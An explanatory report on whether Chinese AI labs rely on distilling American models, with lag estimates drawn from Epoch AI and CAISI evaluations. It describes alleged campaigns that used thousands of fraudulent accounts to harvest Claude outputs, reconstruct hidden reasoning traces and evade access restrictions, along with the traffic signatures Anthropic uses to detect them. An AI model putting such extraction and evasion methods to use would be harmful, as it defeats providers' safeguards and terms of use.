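# Can Chinese AI labs advance the frontier without copying American models?

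## What exactly is in dispute?

Several Chinese companies build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, that come close to the best American ones. Researchers and officials disagree about how the companies managed it. Much of the argument concerns distillation, which means training one model (the student) on answers or worked reasoning produced by another (the teacher). AI companies everywhere use the technique. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a statement from Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, describes it as a legitimate way for a company to turn its own large model into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over Chinese companies distilling American models on a large scale against their owners' wishes, which the US government calls adversarial distillation. If Chinese progress comes mainly from this practice,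 Chinese labs may be able to follow the frontier (the highest capability any AI model has reached at a given time) but not advance it.

Reuters reported both positions on November 17, 2026, in an article that AsiaOne ran as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with how Chinese developers work disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters named none of the three. Both sides accept that Chinese labs train on American models' answers, but they disagree about how much of the catching-up this explains. Neither statement settles what would happen if Chinese labs lost access to those answers, or whether a Chinese lab could ever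 get ahead.

### The companies

Gul observed in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) that the frontier in the United States is largely a contest among three companies: OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic, and Google (which makes Gemini). China has dozens of model makers, six of which matter most to this question.

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund's side project and became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with about 300 employees, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, spun out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen. MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, makes its own family of models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and a video generator called Seedance.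 Most of the six release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The leading American labs mostly keep their best models on their own servers and sell access.

### How a language model is built, and where another model's answers come in

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer gathers a huge collection of text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to give the correct token a higher probability, by minimising the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The resulting model holds a great deal of knowledge but tends to continue a text rather than answer a question. Another model's output can enter the training text by accident, because web pages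 now contain a lot of chatbot writing, or by design, when a developer has a model clean up or rewrite documents.

After pretraining, the model is mid-trained on a smaller, more carefully selected dataset that often includes worked reasoning. It then learns to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning. The prediction task is the same as in pretraining, but the text is now a set of perhaps a million questions with good responses.

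Distillation is used mostly in these two stages, according to Nathan Lambert in *How distillation is used today*. Lambert leads post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, at the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. He had recently returned from a tour of the leading Chinese labs when aiproem interviewed him for *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs*. To distill a model, a developer sends questions to the teacher through its API (a paid connection that lets programs send requests to another company's model), saves the responses and trains the student to predict them. American companies usually hide the teacher's reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that precedes an answer, and Lambert thinks the data would be very hard to train on without it. Anthropic reports catching DeepSeek prompts that asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished response.

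American labs borrow at this stage too. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the US company Thinking Machines pretrained its model Inkling independently but used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start its supervised fine-tuning. That makes Inkling hard to call either a copy or a wholly independent model.

The word "distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. In the method that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean set out in 2015, a student model learns to match a teacher model's whole probability distribution. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives 90% to "Canberra", 7% to "Sydney" and 3% to everything else. A student under the 2015 method learns from all of those numbers, while a student that trains on the teacher's written output gets only "Canberra". In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really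 matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert notes that the 2015 form is impossible through an API, which does not reveal the necessary probabilities. People now use "distillation" to mean training on synthetic data, which is text that a model wrote.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, mainly reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, many times. An automatic check runs the code, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. These attempts must come from the model being trained. According to Interconnects, generating them takes most of the compute, and a lab cannot substitute another model's output.

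A teacher can still make the stage easier to begin, because training has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds. With a success rate of *p* per attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has about a 6% chance of solving it at least once in 64. At one in twenty, the chance is 96%. Example solutions that raise a model's success rate enough for training to work are called cold-start data. American models are a convenient source of them, but a lab can also sample its own model very heavily and keep the rare successes.

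A teacher model can also write the tasks, or grade attempts where no automatic check exists. Anthropic says labs have tried to get Claude to do both. Lambert doubts that the grading matters much, because model graders are messy and the strongest ones cost too much to run at that scale.

### Three claims that the debate runs together

People who argue about distillation tend to move between three claims without marking the change:

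1. Chinese labs could not have built today's models without American outputs.
2. Chinese labs would fall back if American companies cut them off.
3. Chinese labs cannot reach a new capability before American labs do.

A person can accept any one of these and consistently reject the other two.

Suppose Chinese labs did need the outputs of American models in 2024 and 2025, when few labs had long examples of step-by-step reasoning. A lab that started by training on those outputs now has a model that can write such examples itself, so losing access today might do it little harm. Starting that way also wouldn't limit the lab to the American models' level, because reinforcement learning rewards any solution that passes the check, including solutions that no teacher model ever wrote.

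The claim that distillation is indispensable also goes further than the evidence officials usually offer for it. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. But the benefits they list are shorter development times and lower spending, and a method can save time and money without being necessary. The US official in the Reuters report also made a weaker claim, because distillation could be the main reason the gap is narrowing without being the only way to narrow it.

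A proper test of how much a model gained from American outputs would compare two versions that differ only in whether their training data included those outputs, or use the lab's internal records. Logs of requests to Claude show how much a lab collected, but not how much its model improved as a result. Benchmark scores alone cannot separate a lab's own progress from gains through distillation. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* concedes this, even though its publisher, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), is an American think tank that wants stronger protection for US models.

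Suppose instead that a Chinese lab could have built everything alone, but answers from American models were its cheapest source of good examples. Without them, it would have to pay human experts to write solutions or use scarce computing power to generate and filter its own. Its progress would slow, but it could still build everything. Such a lab might also lead in another field. Gul counts ByteDance's Seedance among the most capable video generators, and that would remain true however much help ByteDance needed with text.

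Chinese labs would "fall back" if losing access to American models increased their lag, the time between an American model reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model matching it. Models they had already trained would keep their abilities. The lag might grow permanently or only until a lab builds a substitute, and it might grow at some labs and not at others. Kevin Xu of the investment firm Interconnected Capital expects a temporary and uneven setback. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, he argues that a cut-off would hurt independent labs most and large technology companies less, since companies like ByteDance and Xiaomi have rich data of their own. Testing this would require comparing each lab's lag before and after access tightens. American restrictions in 2026 allow something like this comparison, but the US government also acted against chip supplies, so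 any slowdown would be hard to attribute to the loss of model access.

Finally, Chinese labs could be unable to go first for reasons unrelated to copying. A lab that had never sent a request to an American model might still have fewer chips, run fewer experiments and reach each new capability some months late. Losing access to American models would not hurt such a lab, but it would still never lead. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an article by the research group Epoch AI, makes a similar argument. It says that many of the most notable innovations, including modern language models and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which have abundant computing power, so there is no reason to expect labs with less of it to find new methods faster.

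Copying might also limit a lab's progress, because a teacher model's answers contain only what the teacher can already do. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had trained a Qwen model on answers from OpenAI's o1, warned in November 2024 that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Lambert thinks the limit is soft. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one point ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert credits much of this to good distillation from Opus. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had unrestricted access to its own teacher model, which a Chinese lab does not have. Lambert, too, calls it unlikely that Chinese labs will overtake American ones, and objects only to the idea that distillation rules it out.

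One clear case of a Chinese lab reaching a capability first would refute the claim as worded. The absence of such a case would support it only weakly, since a shortage of computing power would have the same result. The answer also depends on what counts as a capability. Leading in video generation is a less demanding test than leading on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale of model capability.

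### What "independent" can mean

A model can be independent of American models' outputs and still owe a great deal to American research, staff or hardware. Every large language model rests on attention, a mechanism that Google researchers published in 2017, as Osmonbekov notes in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (2026). If reading published papers counted as dependence, OpenAI and Anthropic would be dependent too. People also carry knowledge across borders. Yang Zhilin, a founder of Moonshot, had worked at Google Brain and Meta. Most leading Chinese labs have trained on chips from the American company Nvidia.

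These forms of dependence can occur separately, so a company can do without American chips in one project and use American models' answers in another. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul. Yet Reuters found a February 2026 paper in which researchers from Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating AI agents, which they used to train a smaller model. The paper does not show that LongCat learned from American models' outputs.

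Training on a model's outputs differs from reading papers or recruiting staff because the model's developer may forbid it. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Distillation also differs from stealing code or trade secrets, since it requires neither the teacher model's code nor its parameters. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recalls the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer on charges of such theft. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) reports that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open-weight models, whose terms often allow it.

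### Who holds which position

The American government has taken the hardest line. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns in April 2026, and in July accused Moonshot in particular. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called Moonshot's alleged conduct "a heist", and quotes AI experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless". Anthropic words its position more carefully, saying that Chinese advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, concludes from these disclosures that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering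 alone", which still allows that engineering accounts for most of them.

The Chinese government gives two answers that are somewhat at odds. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless and, in the same statement, defended distillation as a common, neutral technique that US companies also use. The foreign ministry credits China's progress to "high-level scientific and technological self-reliance". Reuters reports that in July talks with US officials in Chengdu, Chinese regulators said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific.

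Outside the two governments, most of the doubters work in research or investment. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that a shortage of computing power pushed Chinese labs to find forms of attention that use less of it. Lambert believes distillation helps, sometimes a lot when a lab is new to a field, but doesn't consider it a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' post-training. Anthropic and Lambert both have a stake in the dispute. Anthropic sells the models in question and has long supported limits on chip exports to China, while Lambert uses synthetic data from other models to build open models. They disagree less about hardware than about distillation. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, and Lambert expects limits on chip sales to have far more effect than any attempt to stop distillation.

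## How far behind American models are Chinese ones?

Most careful estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a wider range of three to twelve months in a report that Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese translation. Much of the spread comes from differences in how analysts convert test scores into months. For example, Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on July 16, 2026, was about six weeks behind on one popular index and about five months behind on another.

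### Turning test scores into months

An analyst first has to put all the models on one scale. Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to test models, vary in difficulty, and few models have taken all of them. A plain average would therefore depend on which tests each developer happened to run. Epoch AI's ECI and the US government's evaluations both use item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest form, the probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

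*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Software then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the observed results. The ECI applies this to whole benchmarks and also estimates how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability. On its scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

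To convert points into time, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available each day, finds the last American record-holder that was no better (scores within one point count as equal) and counts the time since that model held the record. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The longest lag ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it. When the data end, in December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

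Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026, according to the scores Epoch AI used for a later analysis, dated September 1, 2026. Every record-holder in that newer table is still American. Under the same one-point rule, the average lag for January to August 2026 is about seven months, the same as before. That lag is measured from the release of the American model that was matched. Measured from the day a better American model replaced it, the average is six months.

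The lag also varies a good deal around its average, and estimates made in the week of a big Chinese launch measure it at its shortest. On July 15 the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at 153.6 points, roughly level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November, so the lag was nearly eight months. Kimi K3 arrived the next day with 157.3 points, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from February, and the lag dropped to a little over five months. No Chinese model had beaten K3 by September 1, so the lag had grown back to almost seven months.

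K3's score is also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and that range alone is consistent with a lag of four to seven months at launch.

### Why eight points can mean four months or seven

Epoch AI also compared open-weight models with closed ones between January 1 and May 28, 2026. This roughly compares China with the United States, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. The open models trailed by 8 ECI points on average and by four months. But Epoch's own trend has the frontier rising 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

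Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch recalculated every score many times, each time from a random resample of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations, so a model could pass even if the best estimate of its score was a few points lower. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

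The remaining month is within the margin of error. The 8-point gap has a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points, or six to nine months at the trend rate. The frontier also advances unevenly. It rose at about 18 points a year between GPT-5.2 Pro in December and GPT-5.5 Pro in April, and at that rate 8 points take five months.

Six months is the better figure for most purposes. Under the lenient rule, a model with few test results would look closer to the frontier, because its score is very uncertain and it can more easily come out ahead in 5% of the recalculations.

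### Kimi K3 and the claim that China has caught up

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. At the time, Opus 4.8 was seven weeks old, Sol one week and Fable 5 five weeks. The choice of benchmarks favored K3, with 24 covering vision or agent work (multi-step tasks with tools), eight covering coding, and none covering cybersecurity, biology or very hard mathematics.

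K3 also did well in tests that Moonshot did not choose. Arena ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers there preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). In Arena's general text ranking, K3 tied with Sol. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information that the result suggested Chinese labs "might actually just be really good at developing models", and not merely at distilling American ones. He may be right, but we can't tell from votes or benchmark scores how a lab trained its model.

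K3 came third, behind Fable 5 and Sol, on the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. scaling01 calculated the lag on both this index and the ECI by finding the American models just above and below K3 and counting back to their release dates.

| | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Lag from the nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 months | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Lag from fitted trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
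| When Chinese models overtake, if trends hold | Late 2027 | Never |

The ECI column used a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3. Epoch later published a score of 157.3, but K3 still falls between the same two American models, so the gap remains 4.4–5.3 months.

K3 is strong at agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, its early results were below those of GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. The Artificial Analysis ranking may matter more to a company choosing a coding assistant, but the ECI is more useful for judging who can advance the frontier because it accounts for how hard each benchmark is.

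Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, drew a much bolder conclusion from the results in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*, he wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. The couple of weeks in the article's title is roughly the time between K3's launch and those of the newest American models. That time measures the lag only if K3 matches those models, and Moonshot itself said in its announcement that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall.

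In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He noted that Moonshot ran every benchmark at maximum effort, typically using far more tokens than Fable or Sol use on similar tests, and that K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the Chinese trend line. He also quoted the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind, with later training stages closer. Epoch's final score is higher than the preliminary one, so K3 was probably somewhat better than the trend predicted, but its score was still five points below Fable 5's. Fedasiuk's title fits front-end coding, where K3 ranked first, but not general capability.

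### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested Chinese models since 2025. Its first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. In November 2025, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released. In May, CAISI (2026) published a much more detailed evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

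CAISI ran V4 on its own servers and checked its setup by first reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. It committed in advance to nine tests in five fields, so it could not choose them based on the results. Two of the tests use tasks that are not public. One is PortBench, which CAISI built, and the other is a restricted set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the model must work out a new rule from a few examples.

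| Test | Subject | Tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Unfamiliar puzzles | No | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Yes | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | Yes | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
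| FrontierScience | Science problems | Yes | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Yes | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics contest | Yes | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics contest | Yes | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics contest | Yes | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |

CAISI used item response theory to convert these results into scores of 800 for V4 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. Every 400 points on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4's. GPT-5.5 would solve roughly 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. CAISI concluded that V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and estimated that China generally lags the United States by roughly eight months.

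Epoch's ECI scores also put V4 close to GPT-5, at 149.2 points against 150. But Kimi K2.6, which came out four days before V4, scored 151.0, level with GPT-5 Pro from the previous October. CAISI called V4 the best Chinese model it had evaluated, but Kimi K2.6 scored higher on Epoch's scale. The gap between the releases of GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2.6, six and a half months, is therefore a fairer figure for the Chinese lag that April than one based on V4.

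The lag was shorter in the next evaluation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model, released in June, similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December, which put it about six months behind. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, in February.

CAISI has published no overall lag for Kimi K3. Its joint paper with Britain's AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking. In one test, the models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American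 models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Overall, K3 was clearly ahead of the previous best open-weight model and well below the American frontier. Moonshot's 35 benchmarks did not cover hacking.

### Do Chinese labs train for the tests?

A developer can raise its model's benchmark scores without improving it as much at other work. The crude way is to train on the test questions. More often, Mowshowitz argues, a lab concentrates on the kind of short, checkable tasks that popular benchmarks contain. Followers have a stronger reason to do this than leaders, since a high score is the quickest way to show that they have caught up. Epoch AI lists this practice as one reason its estimates of the gap may be too low, noting that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks.

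DeepSeek V4 seems to be a clear example of how the measured gap depends on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. Of the software tests in the table, V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench, which is not public. In its technical paper, DeepSeek acknowledged a larger gap than its chosen benchmarks suggest. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes the company as saying that V4 trails the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months".

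Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8 on PortBench, and judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

Benchmark training is only one possible explanation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored 73% on the public software test and 41% on the private one, almost the same as V4. Either OpenAI also tunes its small models to public benchmarks, or weaker models from any country fall further behind as tasks get longer and harder. The hacking challenges suggest that difficulty matters, because their tasks are public and V4 still scored less than half as much as GPT-5.5. The mathematics contests, where Chinese models look best, are now too easy to distinguish between strong models.

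So self-reported results make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are, in V4's case by several months. CAISI's figures aren't enough to determine how much of that comes from training for the tests and how much from choosing easy ones. The remedy for both is to rely on evaluators who choose the tests in advance and keep some private. Those evaluators estimate the gap at the six to eight months given above.

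### Unreleased American models

American labs do not always release their best models, so comparing released models may understate their lead. The best-documented example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, for a limited set of users. Anthropic staff had access to a version from February 24. scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161, several points above any Chinese model in Epoch's September table.

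Adding Mythos Preview to the American record doesn't change K3's lag, because K3 had only reached the level of American models from February and March. It also hardly moves the frontier, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, with 161.7 points, sixteen days after the Mythos announcement. Mythos Preview matters more for estimating how long Chinese labs will need to reach today's American level. On scaling01's trend lines, a Chinese model reaches 161 points around March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview.

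A lab can still have a model for a substantial time before selling it. The delay was six weeks for Mythos Preview. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later, so Kimi K2.5 passed it nine months after its release but 13 months after its announcement. (The version OpenAI released may have differed from the one it announced.) Chinese labs presumably also hold finished models for a while, but outsiders don't know how long. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing at American labs adds about a month to the true gap. That seems reasonable in ordinary times, but it would be too small whenever an American lab holds back a much stronger model for longer.

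### What a gap of 6% means

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in performance in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%.

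Such a percentage depends a lot on which tests are included. Across all nine tests in CAISI's table, DeepSeek V4 averages 72%, which is 17% lower than GPT-5.5's 87%. Without ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the hacking challenges, the averages are 88% and 92%, and the shortfall is just over 4%, even though the models and the time between them are the same. A percentage gap can also shrink when a test becomes easy, because a leader close to 100% has little room to improve while the follower can still gain.

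On an open-ended scale like the ECI, percentages mean even less, since the zero point is arbitrary. K3's 157.3 is 3% below Fable 5's 162.5, but if Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would be 8%. The five-point difference corresponds to about four and a half months on Epoch's trend.

A falling percentage on a fixed set of tests is still some evidence that Chinese models are improving on those tasks. The gap also appears to have narrowed on short hacking tasks. Mowshowitz reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind before K3, compared with six to ten months a year earlier. On the institute's longer simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

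### November and December 2026

Epoch AI's September table predates Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, all of which American companies were offering by late November. The table's newest Chinese entries are Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, with 156.4 points, and an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 155.2. Both are slightly below K3, although their uncertainty intervals overlap with K3's. Three Chinese companies had come within about two points of one another, but none had reached the level American models had reached in April.

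Extending Epoch's trend would put the frontier at about 169 points in early December, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175. The true figure could well be in the lower part of that range, because no model released between June and mid-August beat Fable 5, which left the frontier below the trend. The Chinese lag depends on how far Chinese labs have got since August, whatever the three new American models score. In early December, the lag is ten months if K3 is still the best Chinese model, but would be six if there is a Chinese model as capable as Fable 5.

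## What is the evidence that Chinese labs trained on American models' answers?

Some Chinese researchers have described the practice in their own papers, so there is little doubt that it happens. It is harder to establish whether it shaped the flagship models that compete with Claude and GPT. American companies and agencies hold most of the evidence on this, and have published summaries but not the underlying records.

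### What the American companies recorded

Anthropic can see what people ask Claude and often has clues to who is asking. In February 2026, it attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese labs. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, and about 150,000 (under 1% of the total) to DeepSeek. Anthropic didn't say how many accounts each lab used, except that Moonshot used hundreds.

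MiniMax's requests to Claude concentrated on coding, tool use and coordinating work. Moonshot's covered a broader range, including data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer, and it later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek's covered general reasoning and grading. DeepSeek also had Claude write replies to politically sensitive questions that would be safe under Chinese censorship. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek used these replies to train its own models to steer away from such topics.

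Anthropic says it identified each lab with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and the Moonshot metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The MiniMax case is the best documented, because Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could compare the timing with MiniMax's published plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

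All this is fairly good evidence of who sent the requests, but Anthropic has to infer their purpose from their pattern. Its main sign of distillation is a prompt that arrives tens of thousands of times in slightly different versions, from coordinated accounts, always aimed at the same skill. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, warns that distillation is hard to detect because people also use the common methods of collecting a model's reasoning for harmless reasons. A lab's engineers might use Claude to write software, or run it on benchmarks to compare it with their own model. The accounts are ambiguous too, because the resellers who provide access mix distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

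DeepSeek's requests, the smallest group, are hard to explain as ordinary use. DeepSeek repeatedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, and there are few reasons to do that except to build training data. It also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme at scale, which looks like reinforcement learning with Claude as the judge. The millions of coding exchanges that make up most of the total could more easily include ordinary work.

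The counts also don't measure how many answers ended up in a training set. An agent may exchange dozens of messages with a model to finish one programming task. At 40 exchanges per task, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 325,000 tasks, and a lab would normally throw away the failures and near-duplicates among them.

In June 2026 Anthropic made a further allegation, against Alibaba, which is by far the largest case. According to SCSP's October report, which collected Anthropic's figures, the company attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The operators allegedly used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, mainly to get help with software engineering and long tasks for agents. The exchanges averaged about 640,000 a day and outnumbered those in the three earlier campaigns combined. SCSP describes all these figures as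 Anthropic's allegations and says no one has independently verified them.

OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. OpenAI told Congress, in a disclosure quoted by Just Security, that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' answers automatically "for distillation". If that is accurate, the code is more direct evidence of purpose than a traffic pattern. Toner (2026), a policy researcher who testified to the Senate in April, said that all three American companies had reported distillation by Chinese firms and considered it a breach of their terms of service. She called Anthropic's report the most detailed. Three separate complaints make it less likely that one company misread its own traffic, although all three compete with the labs they accuse.

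### What the US government added

The White House made the same accusation on April 23, 2026, in memorandum NSTM-4. In it, Kratsios told the heads of federal agencies that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. He also conceded, as quoted by Asia Times, that models built this way do not match the full performance of the original. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander".

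The memorandum adds little evidence to what the companies had already reported. Anthropic's count of 24,000 accounts, published two months earlier, would by itself justify the phrase "tens of thousands". TechRadar describes a State Department cable that asked American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, and the Chinese companies it mentions are the three that Anthropic had named. The government may have had its own sources, but it could have made these statements without them.

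The joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued on September 8 goes much further. The agencies accuse six companies of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and list the models each company used. The table shows Anthropic's counts beside the agencies' claims, as reported in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

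| Company | Claude exchanges, according to Anthropic | American models used, according to the agencies | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000+ | Four Claude, two Gemini and five GPT models, Grok 4 | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million+ | 18 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| MiniMax | 13 million+ | Claude and Gemini models | M2 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million+ | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and agent work in Qwen |
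| StepFun | – | Claude and several versions of GPT-5 | Coding and agent work in Step 4 |
| Z.ai | – | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

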